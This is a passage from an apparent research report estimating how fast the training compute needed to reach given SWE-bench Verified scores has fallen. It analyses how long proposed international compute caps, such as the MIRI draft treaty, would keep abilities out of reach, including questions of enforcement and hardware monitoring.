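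| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3.6-27B | 8.6 | 0.56 | 46× | 0.07× to 29,000× |

The last two pairs have the same compute ratio, but their rates differ almost threefold because one lag is ten weeks shorter. To keep short lags from dominating, we can multiply the four ratios together and spread the total over the sum of the lags:

R = (17.5 × 3.0 × 8.6 × 8.6)^(1/2.62) ≈ 3,900^0.38 ≈ 24

The combined rate of decline is 24× a year. The 90% range is still 1.2× to 440×, because the estimates for Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 rest on the same guess, so their errors don't cancel. Without those two models, the rate is almost the same, at 21×, with a range of 3× to 170×. The two score levels with usable evidence about training compute therefore support a real decline.

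### How other choices change the rate

The 24× baseline depends on several choices that could reasonably have gone the other way. Each row below changes one of them.

| Choice | Combined yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Baseline: first small match at four levels | 24× |
| No near-tie allowed at the 72% level | 44× |
| Match with the least compute, larger sparse models included | 110× |
| Only models whose developers disclosed something about compute | 130× |
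| A teacher's training compute added to each later model | 9× |
| Later models handicapped by 6 points | 9× to 13× |
| Frontier models assumed to have used 3 times more compute than they needed | 4× |
| Least compute known, measured up to December 2026 | 10× |

The choice between sparse and dense models affects the rate more than any other choice about which models and operations to count. Alibaba released the sparse Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and the dense Qwen3.6-27B six days apart in April 2026, and both beat Sonnet 4. Comparing the sparse model with Sonnet 4 gives a rate of about 120× a year, while comparing the dense one gives 10×. The sparse model is the relevant one for a compute cap, but developers can switch from dense to sparse models only once, so a rate that includes the switch will overstate future declines.

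The estimate in the row for disclosed compute is high for the same reason. The row contains only two pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with gpt-oss-20b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and both later models are sparse. The developers who disclosed the most happened to build models that used unusually little training compute, so the better data doesn't make this estimate more trustworthy.

Counting teacher compute has the opposite effect. Qwen3-Coder-Next is the only later model here with a well-documented teacher, and adding that teacher's estimated 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP cuts the model's rate against Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 85× to 7×. Nobody outside the companies knows what teachers the four small models in the baseline had. The 9× in the table assumes that each learned from a teacher that took as much compute to train as Qwen3-Coder-Next's, so it illustrates the possible effect and is not a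 measurement.

The six-point handicap allows for the undeserved advantage of later models on a public benchmark. Its size is roughly what METR's finding in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* implies over a typical lag of eight months. To convert the handicap into time, we can use the trend that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) fitted to 14 results on SWE-bench Verified from October 2024 to July 2026. It found that the odds of solving a task (the share solved divided by the share not solved) grew 5.8-fold a year. Subtracting 6 points from a score of 72.7% lowers the odds from 2.66 to 2.00, which is about two months of progress at that rate.

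Gundlach and colleagues found slower growth among five record-setting models up to November 2025. Their trend works out to 2.7-fold a year, at which the same 6 points correspond to more than three months of progress. Adding these delays to all four lags lowers the combined rate to 13× or 9× a year. Both trends describe leading models, but Alibaba's small models have recently improved faster, so the right correction may be smaller.

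### Selection effects in the pairs

A matched pair compares two models that developers chose to build and release. The formula assumes both lie on the minimum-compute curve, but they may lie off it for several reasons.

The first model to reach a score may have used more compute than it needed. Anthropic built Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write, answer questions and analyse images as well as to code, whereas Mistral built Devstral for coding agents. If a coding specialist could have reached 49% in October 2024 with a third of Claude's compute, the compute ratio for that pair would be 5.8 and its yearly rate of decline would fall from 54× to 12×. Making the same assumption for all four pairs lowers the combined rate to 4×, the lowest figure in the table.

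An excess that large would be somewhat surprising for Claude models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compares each model's score on a benchmark with the score its general ability predicts, and Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. The paper describes this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more heavily for code than Google does. That makes the Claude models a better starting point for coding than Grok 3 was for the general index that MIRI used, though it doesn't show that their training compute was close to the minimum needed for their scores.

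Open-weight models also differ widely in efficiency. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-Coder-Next nearly tied in the Qwen team's tests with the SWE-agent scaffold. But the experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2, from September 2025, took about 12 times as much training compute as Qwen3-Coder-Next, released about four months later. Most of that gap probably existed before either model came out, because the two companies made different design choices. Treating the whole gap as four months of progress would imply that the compute needed falls by more than 1,000× a year.

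The lags may also be too long, because small models come out at intervals and a developer may have had a good enough recipe months before its next release. Devstral Small 1.1 scored 53.6%, well above the 49% it had to match, so Mistral could probably have reached 49% sooner or with less compute. If every lag in the baseline were a month shorter, the combined rate would be 37×.

As with the general rates, measuring only up to the day of a match biases the result upwards. We can instead take the least compute known for each score and measure up to December 2026. At the 49% level that is still the 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP of gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025:

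r = 70^(1/2.12) ≈ 7

The other three levels give rates between 6× and 17×, and all four together give 10×. The longer period also reduces the error in the yearly rate. The compute ratio at the 49% level could be between 15 and 330, which over 2.12 years is 3.6× to 15× a year. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet did use three times the compute it needed, the central rate at this level falls only from 7× to 4×.

This calculation probably understates progress at lower scores. By late 2026, few developers had reason to train a model that solves only half of SWE-bench Verified, so a recipe needing less compute could exist unused. The calculation still makes a very fast decline hard to believe. At 60× a year, the compute needed for 49% would have dropped below 4 × 10^21 FLOP by December 2026, nearly a hundredth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-20b.

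The record also leaves out runs whose compute nobody has disclosed, including those behind small closed models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 49.3% about three months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 49%. Epoch AI thinks training o3-mini probably took less than 10^25 FLOP because the model is small. That would imply a decline of at least 15× a year, and much more if the training took far less than 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 mini may have come close to Sonnet 4's score within three months, but its training compute is unknown.

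In the comments below *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader noted that the best open-weight models seemed to need about a tenth as much compute as the best closed ones. One reply attributed this mainly to scarce compute data for closed models and to closed developers' lack of interest in small training runs. Another pointed out that testers prioritize frontier models, so small ones are tested less consistently. As a result, the data can be missing both an efficient closed model that should have started the curve and a small model that should have lowered it.

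The central figure of 15× is roughly the geometric mean of the 24× measured up to each match and the 10× measured up to December 2026. The low end, 3×, is roughly the bottom of the 90% range for the two better-documented levels. The high end is a judgement based on how far the known minimum at the 49% level lies above what a 60× rate would predict. Neither end is a formal confidence limit, because no statistical method can correct for models that nobody trained or disclosed.

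### Published estimates for software engineering

Nobody seems to have published a catch-up rate for training compute on a coding-agent benchmark. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (May 2025), a set of notes for an update to the AI 2027 forecast, looked for one. Its author, Eli, thought SWE-bench was the most promising source because it had the most submissions, but he could not find enough data on efficiency. He suspected that the trend would be at least a bit faster than on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because coding agents benefit more from post-training.

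The notes estimate that compute requirements fell by more than 10× a year for mathematics and coding, compared with 2.5× to 3.5× on most other measures. The 10× figure comes from comparing generations of Qwen models over only seven months, and the coding tests were not agent tasks. Eli's overall estimate was about 4× a year, which he raised to 6.3× to allow for methods that work better at larger scales.

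A forum debate from 2025 tried to settle the matter with a bet. One participant doubted that efficiency gains had ever been reliable over several years. Another proposed testing this on agent tasks such as SWE-bench. GPT-4 was then two years old, so a model trained with a tenth of its compute should by now do at least as well. The proposer then noticed that DeepSeek-V3 might already have won the bet, but had to correct the arithmetic, because DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. With a lag of 1.75 years, the rate is

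r = (2 × 10^25 / 3.4 × 10^24)^(1/1.75) ≈ 2.8

The sceptic replied that a rate of 3.5× a year would have required a ninefold saving over that period. He also argued that GPT-4 had been inefficient and that DeepSeek-V3 might have learned from a stronger model, both of which would make the estimate of 2.8× too high. The proposer considered DeepSeek-V3 clearly better than GPT-4 at agent tasks. If so, matching GPT-4 would have taken less compute than DeepSeek-V3 used, and the rate should be higher. Neither produced matched SWE-bench scores, so the exchange mostly shows how hard it was to find two cleanly comparable models before small open models became good at agent work.

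The closest published estimate for software tasks is 3.5× a year, from Whitfill and colleagues. Its interval of 1.9× to 37× includes 15×. It measures frontier progress rather than catch-up, and it excludes Chinese models, which account for most of the recent matches on SWE-bench Verified.

Price declines are another, though loose, comparison. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given score on SWE-bench Verified fell by a factor of 3.3 a year, with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 22. When they included every model, rather than only those that beat earlier ones on score or price, the estimate was 1.1. They could not fit a separate trend for open-weight models because nearly all the models in their coding data were closed.

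A play-money prediction market, *By what factor will the cost for SotA SWE-agents drop*, produced a much larger number. Traders forecast how far the cost of scoring 43% on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, would fall from $2,700 between mid-2024 and mid-2025. The organiser revised the baseline and then settled on a drop of between 50× and 250×. The result is weak evidence about training compute, because early agents were wasteful to run and a better scaffold can cut that cost without any change in training.

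### Whether coding has fallen faster than other abilities

The central rate for coding is higher than most of the general estimates, including Anson Ho's best guess of 10× a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. It is almost the same as MIRI's median of 16×, which comes from the method most similar to the one used here.

The compute needed may well be falling faster for coding, because coding suits reinforcement learning unusually well, but the data can't confirm this. The 3× to 60× range for coding covers nearly all of Ho's 2× to 50× interval, and changing a single choice in the sensitivity table moves the coding rate by more than the difference between 10× and 15×.

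Distinguishing a yearly decline of 15× from one of 10× would require more accurate compute figures or much longer lags. If each model's compute is uncertain by a factor of 3, a single pair would need a lag of almost four years for the error in its rate to shrink to a factor of 1.5. SWE-bench Verified may not stay in use that long, since *From BERT to Frontier Agents* predicts that it will stop separating the best models after about two years. Epoch AI now publishes a software engineering index that combines several benchmarks and could outlast any one of them. It has not yet used the index to estimate how fast the compute requirement for coding is falling.

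## How long a fixed cap keeps an ability out of reach

If the compute needed for an ability falls 15× a year, a cap at one tenth of today's requirement keeps that ability out of reach for about ten months. The calculation takes two numbers. Let K be the cap, and let m be the margin, which is the training compute the ability needs today divided by K. If the requirement falls r-fold a year, it will be mK / r^T after T years. It reaches the cap when r^T = m, so the cap's protective life in years is

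T = ln m / ln r

The table covers the plausible range for coding, 3× to 60× a year, with a central rate of 15×. It also includes two best guesses for AI in general, Anson Ho's of 10× and Aaron Scher's of 20×.

| Margin | 3× a year | 10× | 15× | 20× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 years | 6 months | 5 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 1.0 years | 10 months | 9 months | under 7 months |
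| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 2.0 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years | 2.3 years | 1.7 years |

Because the formula uses the logarithm of the margin, a much stricter cap lasts only a little longer. If the compute needed falls 15× a year, each tenfold cut in the cap adds ten months. For the same reason, an error in the compute estimate has a limited effect. If the true margin is three times the estimate, the cap lasts five months longer. An error in the rate matters more, since a cap with a hundredfold margin could last anywhere from just over one year to more than four, depending on the rate.

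The formula also assumes that the minimum training compute declines smoothly, but it actually falls in steps, so a cap can fail some months before or after the calculated date.

### Three caps and the 70% level

Claude Sonnet 4, trained with an estimated 5 × 10^25 FLOP, scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified in May 2025. The next table compares the formula's predictions from that starting point with the first model in the record to score roughly 70% under each cap.

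| Cap (FLOP) | Margin | Predicted life at 15× (60× to 3×) | First model beneath the cap | Actual life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 0.5 | none | Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | none |
| 10^25 | 5 | 7 months (5 to 18) | GLM-4.7, December 2025 | 7 months |
| 10^24 | 50 | 17 months (11 to 43) | Qwen3-Coder-Next, February 2026 | 8 months |

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have blocked this level at all. It would have stopped Claude Opus 4 but not Sonnet 4, which came out the same day and scored just as well. Even if Anthropic used more than 10^26 FLOP on Sonnet 4, GLM-4.7 would have reached this level under the cap by December 2025, with about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

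GLM-4.7 also reached the score under the 10^25 cap, exactly when the formula predicts. This is weak support, since the same guess about Sonnet 4's compute helped set the 15× rate. An efficient model missing from the record could have done so earlier, so the actual lives in the table are upper limits.

The 10^24 cap failed in half the predicted time because developers switched to sparse models such as Qwen3-Coder-Next, which used a third of the permitted compute. Under the stricter rule that a model must equal Sonnet 4's own score, the cap lasted almost eleven months, until Qwen3.6-35B-A3B came out in April 2026. Every dense model in the record is still above this cap. The closest, Devstral Small 2, scored 68.0% with roughly 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The next fiftyfold reduction in training compute may well take longer, since the switch to sparse models can't happen twice.

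### The caps that researchers have proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international control of AI. Four would ban training runs above a set number of FLOP. The lowest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a cap ten times as high in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would both allow a thousand times as much compute as the MIRI draft.

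| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none stated |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 | 10^25 |

The caps differ because they serve different aims. The MIRI proposal is meant to stop general AI from advancing at all, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. Its cap is therefore below the compute used to train many of those models. Aguirre wants to limit AI to tools that help people with their work, and to forbid general systems that could replace workers one for one. His cap leaves room for larger models than today's, since even Grok 4 took about half the compute he would allow.

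A cap of 10^27 FLOP would not have prevented any of the coding scores in this report. It also doesn't separate tools from autonomous systems, because Qwen3-Coder-Next already works through a programming task by itself for more than a hundred turns, and its training took about a three-thousandth of the compute the cap allows. A cap at this level can only block abilities that no model has yet. If one of those would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, the cap would delay it by ten months if the required compute falls 15× a year, or by about two years if it falls 3× a year.

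### The case against a fixed cap

Critics can turn the formula into an argument with four premises:

1. The compute requirement keeps falling at its past rate after the cap takes effect.
2. The benchmark score stands for the ability that governments want to block.
3. Governments leave the cap where it is.
4. Developers may do whatever they like with runs below the cap.

If all four are true, the cap fails after ln m / ln r years. Supporters of caps have an answer to each, though some answers are much stronger than others.

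### Whether the requirement would keep falling

Some of the past decline depended on teacher models that a cap would have prohibited. For example, a cap of 10^24 FLOP, imposed early enough, would have ruled out Qwen3-Coder-Next's main teacher, and so would probably have kept the ability out of reach for longer than eight months. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would have allowed that teacher.

A cap that starts now can't keep existing abilities out of reach, because anyone can download strong models to use as teachers. The MIRI draft counts 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025, and concedes that nobody can stop people from using those with published weights. Instead, it would limit any further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP.

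Coding agents could still improve a lot under that limit. Shen and colleagues doubled Qwen3-32B's score with fine-tuning that used too little compute to trigger even monitoring under the draft. SkyRL-Agent's reinforcement learning and the later training of Qwen3-Coder-Next would probably need approval, but on the estimates used here neither would exceed the limit.

Student models rarely do much better than their teachers, however, so published models help mainly with abilities they already have. The past rate is a fair guide to how soon small models could reach today's open-weight scores under a cap, but a poor guide to abilities beyond those scores, because nobody would have a teacher model for them.

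Better algorithms also come from experiments, and a cap might prevent the experiments that need the most compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, he added up the compute used to train every model for that paper. The experiments behind the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no training because they only made the same calculations run faster.

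Barnett then estimated that about half of the 36 would have been possible under a limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and about half under a limit of eight H100 chips. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But among the experiments that needed substantial compute, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. At that pace the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a limit at that level might begin to slow progress.

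His limits apply to all the compute a developer uses in a given period, so they are tighter than a cap on single runs, which would allow any number of smaller experiments. But he counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failed attempts, later full-scale tests and all post-training research. Omitting the full-scale tests may matter most. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small runs but fail in large ones.

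Gundlach and colleagues give the strongest reason to expect a slowdown. If the main innovations save more compute in larger runs, regulatory limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. A new method that depended on scale as strongly as the Transformer, and cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 at 10^25 FLOP, would cut it by a factor of about 5 at 10^24 and less than 3 at 10^23. Researchers limited to small runs might not notice its value.

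But the same study found that most innovations do not behave like this. When the team removed four improvements made since 2017 from a modern Transformer, its performance still improved with compute at nearly the same rate. The improvements saved about as much in small runs as in bigger ones, so developers would keep those savings under a cap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that even the strictest hardware controls would not stifle progress in language models, and cites DeepSeek-V3, which came close to the frontier despite limits on hardware. But DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the compute that the MIRI draft would allow, so it is weak evidence about progress under a cap that strict.

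Automated research could make the requirement fall faster than it has so far, and a training cap doesn't stop anyone from using existing models to search for better algorithms. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, explains that automated researchers could keep speeding up their own progress if every doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles training efficiency. Published estimates fall both above and below that threshold. Ho leans against such a runaway process because he expects a shortage of compute to hold it back. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at about 15% if AI research is automated. At that rate, a cap set at a tenth of the compute an ability requires would keep it out of reach for about ten weeks.

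### Whether the score stands for the ability that matters

The measured lag of open-weight models in general is about four months longer on private tests than on public ones. If the same is true of small open models, a cap would keep the underlying ability out of reach for about four months longer than the public score suggests. That matters for a cap that lasts seven months but makes little difference to one that must last ten years.

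Using more compute at run time can shorten the time a cap keeps an ability out of reach, because a model trained below the cap may reach a prohibited ability by reasoning for longer or making more attempts. Aguirre's proposal also limits running a model to 10^20 FLOP per second. Small coding agents would use far less than that, since a system running Qwen3.8-27B at the limit could complete about 900 tasks every second.

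A more basic difficulty is that the proposals aim to prevent systems that could escape human control, and nobody knows how much compute those would take. The margin m in the formula is therefore unknown, and it could be less than 1, in which case the cap would block nothing. The MIRI proposal acknowledges this. It says limiting abilities directly would be preferable, but no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so it sets the cap well below the level at which danger was expected with the algorithms of 2025. The coding record can't be used to estimate m for these systems, but it does show how quickly a margin can disappear.

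### Lowering the cap

The MIRI paper compares its cap with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Unlike the energy in a kiloton, which is fixed, the ability that a given number of FLOP can produce increases every year.

The MIRI draft therefore sets out a procedure for lowering its cap. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the cap at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would expire after 30 days unless an executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. Either country could veto it. The procedure is fast enough in principle, since a compute requirement that falls 15× a year falls by only about a fifth in 30 days. It would be harder to get two rival governments to agree repeatedly to lower the cap.

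They would often have to agree on a lower cap. To keep pace with a 15× annual decline, a cap that started at 10^24 FLOP would have to be below 7 × 10^22 after one year. After 20 months it would pass 10^22, where monitoring begins in the MIRI draft. If the decline were 3× a year, the cap would reach 10^22 after just over four years.

Governments would also have to act before anyone trained the dangerous model, since lowering the cap afterwards would not remove the model. To provide a warning, the MIRI draft would require developers to report every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP in advance, and the technical body could test the resulting models to see how much ability a given amount of compute now produces. This would work for gradual progress but could miss a sudden improvement, or one that somebody developed in secret.

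There is pressure to raise, rather than lower, thresholds that only trigger other duties. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. EU officials can raise or lower the threshold, but they would have to raise it to supervise only the leading models. Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which would cover all models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Because it would rise with the largest run, it suits supervision but would defeat the purpose of a cap.

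### Restricting work below the cap

A slower decline lengthens a cap's life more than a lower cap does. At 15× a year, a tenfold margin lasts ten months. If restrictions on research cut the rate to 3×, the same margin would last 2.1 years, and at 1.5× it would last 5.7 years. For a halt of 20 years, a tenfold margin is enough only if the requirement falls no faster than

r = 10^(1/20) ≈ 1.12

or about 11% a year. Starting with a thousandfold margin raises the permissible rate to only 1.41. A halt that long therefore depends almost entirely on stopping algorithmic progress.

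In *The Closing Window*, Barnett also expects that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI's draft treaty would restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on faster or more efficient AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques from an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The treaty's staff would see all the code and data.

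The draft justifies these restrictions by citing a decline of 3× a year. Scher, its lead author, has separately estimated the catch-up rate at 20×. If he is right, restricting research is much more urgent, and there is a much greater risk that a partial restriction would not be enough.

Restrictions on research would be hard to enforce, because researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate and a state could hide a classified programme. The MIRI paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so governments could interview them and track where they work. Barnett adds that rules for human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves. The MIRI paper saw no obvious sign in August 2025 that existing models could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Its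 plan to let everyone keep running those models depends on that judgement, which becomes less safe with each new generation. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how much a ban on research would slow the fall in the training compute needed.

### The monitoring floor

A government can lower a cap only so far. At some point, a prohibited run fits on hardware that is too common to monitor. The MIRI draft would allow unmonitored clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, such a cluster performs

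16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

It would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The authors consider two years long enough to make a secret run above the cap impractical.

At the same speed, training Claude Sonnet 4 would have taken about a century. The small and sparse models that followed are much closer to the floor:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
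|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 60.7 | 3.0 × 10^23 | 7 months |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.6 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 8 months |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73.4 | 6.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.0 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 12 years |

These times are underestimates, especially for sparse models, which use chips inefficiently. By OpenAI's figure of roughly 210,000 chip-hours, training gpt-oss-20b would take 18 months on 16 chips instead of seven. The times also leave out failed runs and generating training data with a teacher model.

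Suppose that a secret training run is practical if it takes three months, which allows about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next is within a factor of 3 of that limit, or about 6 if the secret run's chips run as slowly as OpenAI's did. If the compute needed for a 70% score falls 15× a year, the larger of those gaps would close eight months after February 2026. At 3× a year, it would take 20 months. Qwen3.8-27B used about 46 times as much compute as the secret run allows. From its release in August 2026, that gap would close in 17 months at 15× a year and in three and a half years at 3×.

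The floor itself also moves. Barnett's 2025 paper cites growth of about 1.3× a year in the computing speed that a dollar buys. If g is that growth rate and d is the distance to the floor, the time left is

ln d / (ln r + ln g)

If the training compute needed for a given score falls 15× a year, cheaper chips shorten the wait by only about 9%, compared with almost a fifth if it falls 3× a year. Banning research on better chips, as the MIRI draft proposes, would therefore help most if algorithmic progress had already slowed.

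Governments may lose track of clusters much larger than 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Outsiders can still find most data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

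Enforcing a cap of 10^24 would therefore require a record of nearly every AI chip from the factory onwards, because inspectors couldn't rely on spotting large buildings. That is possible for new chips because so few companies make them, but many older chips have unknown owners. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret sites. They warn that several small data centres could share one training run, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

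Barnett says compute-based control ends once a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. For comparison, one H100 running for a year at the speed assumed above performs about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used to train Qwen3-Coder-Next. If the compute needed for a 70% score falls 15× a year, a year-long run on one H100 would be enough ten months after Qwen3-Coder-Next's release. If it falls 3× a year, reaching that point would take a little over two years.
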